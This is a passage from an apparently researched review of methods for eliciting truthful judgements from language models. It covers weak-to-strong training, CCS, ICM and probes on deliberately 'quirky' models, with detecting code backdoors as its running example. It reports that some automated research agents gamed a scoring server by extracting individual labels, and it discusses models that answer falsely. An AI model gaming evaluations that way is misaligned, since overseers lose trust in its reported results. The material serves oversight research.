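Weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the strong model not fitting its labels perfectly, because a perfect fit would copy every mistake and give a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

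EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, suggests thinking of the labels as better evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth. The strong model starts out favouring the truth because pre-training has made it salient, but enough labels can shift it towards the rules of thumb, as in the earlier calculation with description lengths.

Burns and colleagues found that larger strong models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. This might not hold when people are the supervisors, because pre-training on human text teaches a model a great deal about what people get wrong, whereas nobody trained the strong models to imitate small language models. An appendix to their paper therefore tests what happens when imitation is easy.

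The first of these tests used probes on school science questions. Each weak supervisor received only part of the strong model's activations, from 10 to 1,000 numbers, while the strong probe received them all. The strong probe could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers, and it did hardly any better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues then made equally accurate labels with random errors, and the strong probe did much better than those labels. When they added random errors to the labels from the supervisor that received 300 numbers, the strong probe averaged out the added errors but kept the systematic ones, so it only recovered about that supervisor's original accuracy.

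In another test they fine-tuned whole models on labels with the same error rate but different errors. They flipped the labels of random examples, of the longest or shortest ones, or of those that a correctly trained strong model was least or most certain about. The PGR varied widely. The strong model quickly learned the errors when they were on the longest examples, but it often kept improving throughout training when they were random. So even if we know that a team of reviewers is right 80% of the time, we can predict little about what a model would learn from their labels.

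In the last test, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. This is an extreme case, but a model that can predict a reviewer's verdict on a program has much the same information without being told.

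*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a proof that a strong model can surpass its supervisor if pre-training has already brought it close enough to a good solution. Under the proof's assumptions, the strong model's performance first improves and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias, meaning its systematic error.

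### Later attempts to close the gap

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The strong model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). In the original experiments, the confidence loss had also helped little when the models were this close in size. Training a fresh copy of the strong model on its predecessor's answers gave no consistent gain, and neither did using probes to correct the weak labels or filter out suspicious ones.

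In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chat response people prefer. The best performance gap recovered (PGR) they reached was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods.

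These agents had help that developers would lack in the backdoor case. They could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Some worked out individual labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers caught this and disqualified those entries, but the remaining entries also benefited from the feedback. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence for the method than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed it on those tasks.

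One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, tackles systematic mistakes directly. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule:

Pr(true | label) ∝ Pr(label | true) × Pr(true).

A supervisor's label changes a statement's probability less when the supervisor is less reliable. Suppose the strong model gives a statement a 0.7 probability of being true, and the supervisor labels it false. If the supervisor correctly rejects 90% of false statements of this kind but wrongly rejects 40% of true ones, the new probability is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.51. If the supervisor wrongly rejected only 5% of true statements, it would be about 0.11.

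When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was within the noise. They think the base model's own preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. The method also has to estimate the supervisor's error rates without any correct labels, partly from whether the strong model's answers match the supervisor's labels. If those answers are predictions of what most people think, the method will shift the labels towards popular opinion.

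Success on one property doesn't guarantee success on another. Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, found that fairness and robustness could improve from a weak model to a strong one when they trained both models for these properties, but privacy did not. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, report gains in "honesty", by which they mean declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. A model could learn to do this and still repeat its reviewers' mistakes about backdoors.

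### Training only on easy questions

Developers can avoid most wrong labels by leaving out statements that people find hard, but they then depend on easy-to-hard generalisation. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they were trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

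Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had more success with exam questions and trivia. They mainly used Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta, and compared three accuracies on hard questions: with no training examples, with easy ones and with hard ones. Their measure was

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

Easy examples usually produced between 70% and 100% of the accuracy gain on hard questions that hard examples produced, even when the model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt. On college science questions, the share was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade, where pupils are eight or nine years old. The model can still get many hard questions wrong when this share is high. If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples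 produce 70% of the gain, but the model still gets 43% of the questions wrong.

Hase and colleagues also found that, on the science questions, easy examples with 10% wrong labels produced better results than hard examples with 20% wrong labels. They suggest that a few easy examples might prompt the model to answer according to an internal representation of truth, which would work at any level of difficulty. They acknowledge that the test questions might have been in the models' pre-training data, and that they could only use questions that people had reliably answered.

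Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, think such results are too optimistic. They rated the difficulty of questions from six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, using a statistical model in which a language model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))). They sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly at neighbouring levels. When the gap between levels was large enough, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with how difficult the questions were for the models.

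This last finding makes the disagreement less serious for the proposal. Most models get the hardest questions in Kordi and colleagues' ranking wrong, so there may be little knowledge to elicit. The proposal is for statements that people find hard but the model can work out, and Hase and colleagues' questions are closer to such statements. Kordi and colleagues also started with models already trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning may have had less to bring out.

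The training method may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning worked best. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

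A model can also learn the wrong rule from easy questions, apply it to hard ones, and still score well. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models to choose the better of two responses on one kind of task and tested them on another. Their largest model, LLaMA-30B, seemed to generalise well. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones. After training on Python programming, it was right on 84% of questions about US history, where guessing would score 50%.

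They then built tests in which following the instruction conflicted with features that usually accompany it. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. It also preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all 69 pairs of training and test tasks, its choices were correct 66% of the time, but they matched the more probable text 70% of the time. Larger models generalised better to harder questions and new subjects but not, on average, to the tests with these conflicts.

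Clymer and colleagues designed these tests to expose failures, so we cannot use the scores to estimate how often a reward model would fail in ordinary use. But the scores cast doubt on easy-to-hard results from exam questions. The correct answer to an exam question is also what a well-informed person would write, so a model that had learned to imitate such a person would also score well.

### Better labels with help from AI

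In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike proposes improving poor labels before training on them. People could, for example, compare responses with the help of an AI assistant, judge debates between models, or divide a task into parts small enough to check. Developers would then train their most powerful model on these judgements, using the best weak-to-strong method they have.

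In the earlier example, unaided reviewers misjudge 80 of 200 difficult statements. If an assistant that points out suspicious code reduced that number to 30, even a model that merely imitated its labellers would get 170 right instead of 120. Some statements would also move from the hard set to the easy one, so the model would not have to generalise as far.

The remaining 30 statements mislead a reviewer and an assistant working together. Their mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a strong model could learn them too. If the assistant is a copy of the strong model, it may overlook the same backdoors. The earlier objection to better graders still applies, since the model may have learned only to predict the assisted reviewer.

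The plan has to bridge four orders of magnitude in computing power. Leike's educated guess is that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of them, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight and other techniques would then have to cover the last one or two.

Leike also prefers not to rely on generalisation that nobody can check, and suggests using weak-to-strong training as a test instead. Developers would train their main model with scalable oversight, train a separate reward model on human labels, and use it to evaluate the main model.

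### What a good set of statements would contain

With any method, developers need a set of labelled statements that makes truth easier to learn than other features that could predict the labels. About half the statements should be true within each topic, length and level of difficulty. Canavan and colleagues found that imbalanced training sets sometimes made elicitation methods less accurate. But balancing the obvious features may not be enough. Wen, Qiu and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, and their agents still grouped programs by the AI model that had written them as a shortcut. In the backdoor example, if engineers plant every backdoor themselves and take the clean programs from elsewhere, a model might learn to recognise the engineers' style, so they should edit the clean programs as well.

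The statements also need to vary in form. Negated statements and instructions to answer wrongly made probes more reliable, and a training set for the backdoor should include both, in different wordings. It would also be useful to include Clymer and colleagues' $100 offer.

Statements on which truth and popular opinion differ are the hardest to find. They matter because only they lower the training score of a model that imitates its reviewers. Sources include common misconceptions and security flaws that went unnoticed for years in widely used software. But the pre-training text often contains the corrections, so a model that imitates well-informed people would judge these cases correctly. New backdoors that engineers have planted and a panel of reviewers has missed are better, since nobody has published the answer.

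Developers should keep some of these statements out of training and use them to test the model. EleutherAI argues that even when a model generalises as intended, people need something more reliable than ordinary human judgement to verify it. The reserved statements provide such a check for the cases they cover. If the model repeats the panel's mistakes on them, it has probably learned to predict reviewers, whereas correct answers show that it does better than the panel, though not necessarily better than the engineers.

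## Searching for truth without labels

The methods described so far need people to label at least some statements, and a model can always learn to predict what the labeller would say. Some researchers have tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Exactly one of "this program contains a backdoor" and "this program contains no backdoor" is true, whatever anybody thinks. If few other features in a model hold for exactly one of a statement and its negation, developers could search for such a feature without knowing which statements are true. The search would work the same way for statements people can't check.

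### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Collin Burns led this work at Berkeley a year before the OpenAI paper. Like a supervised probe, CCS leaves the model unchanged and looks for a direction in its activations.

The researcher collects yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both and records its activations at the end of each.

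The most obvious difference within a pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher removes this difference by normalisation, which means subtracting the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text. Suppose only two activations matter. One is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", and the other is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

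| Text | Before | After, if half the correct answers are "Yes" | After, if all of them are "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", where "Yes" is correct | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| "No", where "Yes" is correct | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| "Yes", where "No" is correct | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | none |
| "No", where "No" is correct | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | none |

Normalisation leaves only truth if the correct answers are balanced between "Yes" and "No", but it removes truth as well if they are all "Yes". This could be a problem when asking whether a program has a backdoor, since most programs don't and the correct answer would usually be the same.

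Next, the researcher fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Instead of comparing these with labels, training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that gives both statements a probability near 0.5. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, they add up to 1, but the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. If both are 0, the probabilities are confident but inconsistent, and the loss is 1.

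To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first example. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They pointed out that conjunctions could supply this bit instead. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the end where these conjunctions lie should be the false end. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make the method fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

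Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, identifying a text's topic and choosing the likelier end to a story. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of direct questioning.

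In 2022 it was surprising that this worked. CCS probes trained on one task usually did well on others, and a handful of pairs was enough to train some of them. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But this is weak evidence that CCS is robust to misleading text, because the same prompt hardly affected most of the other models. CCS reached only 61.7% accuracy on GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots.

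Another result from Burns and colleagues suggests that logic contributed little. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each pair vary most. PCA doesn't use the fact that probabilities should add up to 1, yet it scored 70.1%. Most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs, which make truth stand out if nothing else differs more.

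### Burns's plan for finding the model's own view

Even a perfect CCS probe might find what people would say is true instead of the model's own view, since that feature also gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. Burns recognised this and offered four hypotheses about how developers could get round it:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. For a random question, it may help the model to work out what is true and what people think is true. Working out what Bill Gates thinks would rarely help, unless the text mentions him.
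2. Developers can find all of these features. They might run CCS once, then look for another direction that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the one they already have, and so on.
3. One of the features is the model's own view, as Burns's argument about text prediction implies.
4. Developers can pick it out without labels. Burns usually imagined two to eight candidates, which would take one to three bits of information to tell apart. He thought even 1,024 candidates, or ten bits, would probably not be very different.

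He suggested using confidence to supply one of these bits. People don't know the answers to very hard questions, so the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5 on them. The feature for the model's own view should give probabilities near 0 or 1 whenever the model knows the answer. Developers would keep the feature whose probabilities stay near 0 or 1 on these questions.

This wouldn't work if the model also represented what a misaligned AI would say, since that feature would be confident too. Burns noted that the two features would give different answers exactly where the misaligned AI would lie. To simulate a deliberate liar, the model presumably has to represent when it is lying. The activations that produce the liar's answers should therefore predict these differences better than the activations that produce the honest answers. He presented this as a rough sketch rather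 than a tested method.

The confidence test assumes that people who don't know an answer are unsure of it. That is reasonable for an unproved conjecture in mathematics, but reviewers who find no backdoor in a program often conclude that there isn't one. If they would give "no backdoor" a probability of 0.95, the feature for their opinion would look as confident as the feature for the model's own view. The proposed way of listing the features also has a problem. Truth and human opinion are strongly correlated because they agree on most statements, so developers who found human opinion first and then required the next feature to be uncorrelated with it would miss the feature for truth.

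The main objection is to the first hypothesis. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that to predict text from the internet, a model would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. There could easily be hundreds of such features, agreeing and disagreeing in complicated ways. Nine bits are enough to tell 500 features apart, so the number alone doesn't make it impossible to pick out truth. But each bit requires a test that truth passes and about half of the remaining candidates fail. Testing for consistency and confidence may not rule out the beliefs of astrologers and party loyalists, who are often both consistent and confident.

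There might be far more than hundreds. Suppose a model stores 300 unrelated facts, each along its own direction, so that negating a statement reverses its activations. A probe can take either end of each direction to mean "true". Either way, a statement and its negation get opposite answers, so 2³⁰⁰ probes are consistent, but only one of them gets every fact right. Picking it out takes 300 bits, as much information as a label for every fact. Real models are surely better organised than this, but if a model grouped facts by who believes them, we would still have to choose which end means "true" for each group.

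Paul Christiano was less worried about rival features. He thought that if truth is something as simple as a single direction, stricter consistency checks should be enough to rule out any similarly simple rivals.

### What the loss allows and what CCS finds

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The property could be anything, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

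(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is 0. No probe for truth can do better.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any imperfect probe can be turned into a probe for any other property without changing its loss. On each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, we replace both probabilities by 1 minus themselves. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The original loss is slightly biased towards low probabilities, so it would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 in this example. They removed this bias before proving the theorem, and their version of the loss is 0.02 both times.

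The theorems describe what the loss permits, which isn't necessarily what a linear probe will learn. It can find a property only if the activations contain something that tracks that property and flips between "Yes" and "No". Many properties won't meet this condition, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which features CCS finds in practice.

Researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS, PCA and a clustering method had all judged the reviews well without these words, but did no better than chance with them. PCA and clustering instead sorted the prompts by their last word, as did many of the CCS probes.

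Nobody would add such words to real data, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. However, the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so a model that used this description would predict that the next speaker would agree with her. This makes the result weaker evidence against the methods. They also acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

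In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the question. The task was to identify the topics of short texts, and the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, but remained accurate on other topics. The other CCS probes were right about companies too. The two groups differed only in the random numbers from which training started, so a researcher who ran CCS once could have ended up with either kind of probe. PCA and clustering mostly remained accurate.

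A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods missed them because something else was more salient. In an instruction-tuned version of another model, Alice's opinion had this effect only when the prompt repeated it several times.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove such distractions by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Ideally, the "Banana" prompts would form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, and subtracting each cluster's average would remove the difference between them. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems accompanied by a professor's opinion, it had no appreciable effect.

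A distraction is easier to remove if researchers can vary it on purpose. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, gave models the same input with different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No", or to answer "A" or "B". The activations changed mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which the researchers found without labels. They then removed these directions from a probe that had learned to judge whether responses were safe. The probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.480 when the question was negated, and removing the directions raised it to 0.891.

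The probe still needed labels, so this is only part of an unsupervised method. The approach also requires changing the distraction while keeping everything else the same. Developers can do this when the distraction is an instruction they can reword, but not when it is what people in general would believe about a program, because they can't change that belief without changing the program.

### Labels that predict one another

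CCS requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much stricter method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that a base model can predict from one another. If all the labels follow one idea that the model understands, such as correct arithmetic, the model should be able to infer each label from the rest.

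The score for a set D of statements xᵢ with labels yᵢ is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − I(D),

where I(D) counts contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. To get each probability P, the researchers put the other labelled statements in the model's prompt and see how strongly it expects the label yᵢ.

Suppose there are four statements, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The sum of the logarithms is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels were muddled and each had a probability of 0.6, the sum would be −2.04. Multiplying these sums by α = 50, the value the researchers started from, gives scores of about −21 and −102.

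Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, which is why the score penalizes contradictions. For instance, two different answers to one arithmetic problem can't both be right, so labeling every answer "true" would produce many contradictions. But a single contradiction lowers the score very little when α is 50. In practice the score alone left many contradictions in place, so the search repairs them directly.

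Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick another statement, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two statements and keep the one with the best score.
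4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, accept it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), then go back to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start, but less than 1% once T reaches 1. Accepting such changes early lets the search escape from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

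Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples.

| Task | ICM | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
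| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person per example) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | not tested |

Of these, the blog posts are closest to the case the proposal is meant for, because people are bad at the task. Human judges were right about 60% of the time, while ICM got the model to about 80% without their help. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another reward model scored this assistant, on average, as high as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. Its scores were higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

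Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model to pick the better poem without telling it this rule. ICM did no better than guessing, since mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. They conclude that the method can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model, and that people still have to check whether the model has interpreted the task as intended.

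*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this kind of method works. Many rules can fit a small set of labels, so the method needs a way to choose between them. Favoring rules that are coherent according to the pretrained model is a good one, because pre-training has used more data than anything else available. On this account the method is semi-supervised, and the supervision comes from the pre-training text. People wrote most of that text, so where informed opinion is wrong, the most coherent labels may be wrong in the same way.

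A group's opinions can also be coherent, whether or not they're true. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of a given country. They put the resulting labels in a model's prompt as examples and had the model predict the group's other opinions. On questions about American politics, the model was right 81.9% of the time with ICM's labels and 81.0% with labels from real surveys. On questions about different countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. With labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, the model scored about eight points lower on both.

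This is good news for anyone who wants to represent many points of view, but it supports the objection to Burns's first hypothesis. One model contained a coherent set of opinions for each of many groups, and the same method could bring them out. Mahbub and colleagues chose which group's opinions to bring out, but a developer who asks for the truth has to hope that the question brings out the model's own view.

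### When truth is not the most salient feature

Canavan and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question is enough to pick out truth. They suspected that earlier tests had been too easy in three ways: truth was the most salient feature in the data, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and compared the following methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

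| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | The model's direct answer |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own answers, put back into the prompt as examples over several rounds |
| CCS and PCA | Unlabelled contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels on number comparisons |
| CCS with easy labels | The CCS loss on the hard task plus correct labels on number comparisons |
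| Ensembles | Up to 256 probes, either random directions or PCA components, weighted by how well they agree with the rest or how well they do on number comparisons |

The researchers used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. For comparison, they also used correct labels for some probes and prompts.

They tested *salient distractions* by running all these methods on the paired mathematics solutions that had misled their number-comparison probe. A professor's opinion, probably the most salient distraction, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation in one solution, and within 2 points with a change of tense.

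A second dataset, which needed no additions, contained real claims by politicians and others from a fact-checking website. The claims' accuracy was uncorrelated with whether they were left-wing or right-wing. When the question was about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched political leaning. When the question was whether the claims were factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA components still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Results were similar for online comments. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers depended at least as much on whether it was toxic.

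The *unbalanced data* problem is more like the backdoor. Each example was a series of ten commands that somebody wanted to run on a computer, and the malicious series ended up downloading and running malware. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was unaffected because it had trained only on number comparisons. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

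On mathematics, CCS and PCA became much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as we would expect from the earlier table of activations. When the solutions were all wrong, both methods did as well as on balanced data, or better, although by the same arithmetic the harm should have been just as great. So the simple explanation of why imbalance hurts is at best incomplete, and developers can't easily predict when imbalance will hurt.

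For *unanswerable questions*, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and value judgements in between. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(all scores),

where Var is the variance and the two kinds of statement count equally. If the mathematics scores are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and every value judgement scores 0, relative confidence is 1. If the value judgements are also split evenly between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. No method without labels for this task reached 0.6, though several were good at the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8. Their scores for value judgements were about as extreme as their scores for arithmetic. An engineer who saw a confident score for "this design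 is safe enough" couldn't tell whether the model had an answer at all.

Combining methods helped only in some cases. The ensembles of PCA components did best on the political claims, but when weighted by their success on number comparisons, they were worse at separating right from wrong solutions in the mixed dataset. Across all the tests, no method reliably handled any of the three problems.

These tests don't settle how well the methods would work on a frontier model. Both Llama models date from 2024, and truth seems to become easier to read from activations as models improve. Canavan and colleagues also left out methods that fine-tune the model, including the full form of ICM, and say some of their data were artificial. But the comparison favoured the unsupervised methods in other ways. For example, the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each CCS direction meant "true",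 and developers wouldn't have those labels.

### Why failures would go unnoticed

Developers would use an unsupervised method where they have no labels, so they couldn't measure its accuracy there. The quantities they can measure look the same whether or not the method has worked. CCS can reach a low loss by tracking a reviewer's opinion instead of the truth, and ICM can find labels for that opinion that predict one another very well. Testing the method first on school mathematics would give false reassurance, because truth is the salient feature there.

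Suppose a company runs such a method on 1,000 programs, ten of which have backdoors. The method actually tracks what a competent reviewer would conclude, so it flags only the two backdoors that a reviewer would notice. Engineers confirm that both are real. The method has raised no false alarms and given a confident verdict on every program, and the company has no sign that eight backdoors remain. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure could stay hidden until it causes a catastrophe.

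Some checks need no labels. For example, developers can add a professor's opinion to a random half of the prompts, as in the experiments above, and see whether the verdicts follow it. If they do, the method isn't reading the program. But this check only exposes distractions that somebody thought to test, and it can't reveal an influence that is the same in every prompt.

Christiano advised using whatever labels exist, but being suspicious of a method that performs well only with them, since it may be overfitting. He wasn't sure whether to train on consistency and check with labels, or train on labels and check with consistency. For the backdoor, the labels most worth keeping for a check are those on planted backdoors that a panel of reviewers has missed.

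## Whether activations reveal more than asking the model

Probing a model's activations takes far more work than asking it a question. The extra work is worthwhile if a model's written answer can differ from its internal view, because the activations might then reveal a backdoor even when the model answers that there is none. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at FAR.AI, argues for examining a model's internals because monitoring it from the outside has structural limitations.

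To test whether activations reveal more than asking the model, researchers need models that give false answers to questions they know the answers to, and they need to know which answers those are. Ordinary training doesn't provide models with those answers labeled, so researchers build them. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

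### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built an early set of 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve kinds of question with two possible answers. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly if the name Alice was in the prompt and to make a particular mistake if the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 41 = 74.

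They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. Developers would be in a similar position, because they can check easy answers in situations where they trust the model but want the truth about hard questions in situations where they don't. Alice is always right, so a probe could fit the training labels by tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to write. Bob makes mistakes, so testing the probe with Bob in the prompt shows which of these it has learned.

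That depended mostly on the layer. Early layers contained little useful information. In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the correct answer even when the model went on to write Bob's, while in later layers some of them tracked Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that satisfied

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5),

with AUROC measured on questions like those in training. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. Developers could follow this rule too, since it needs no labels from the situations they distrust.

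The best probes used logistic regression on contrast pairs, the matched "yes" and "no" texts that CCS also uses. Their AUROC averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on these questions, and probes trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87 on hers, so the best probes recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. They recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions after training on easy ones. It recovered only 15% after training on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage is that it can train on unlabelled hard questions.

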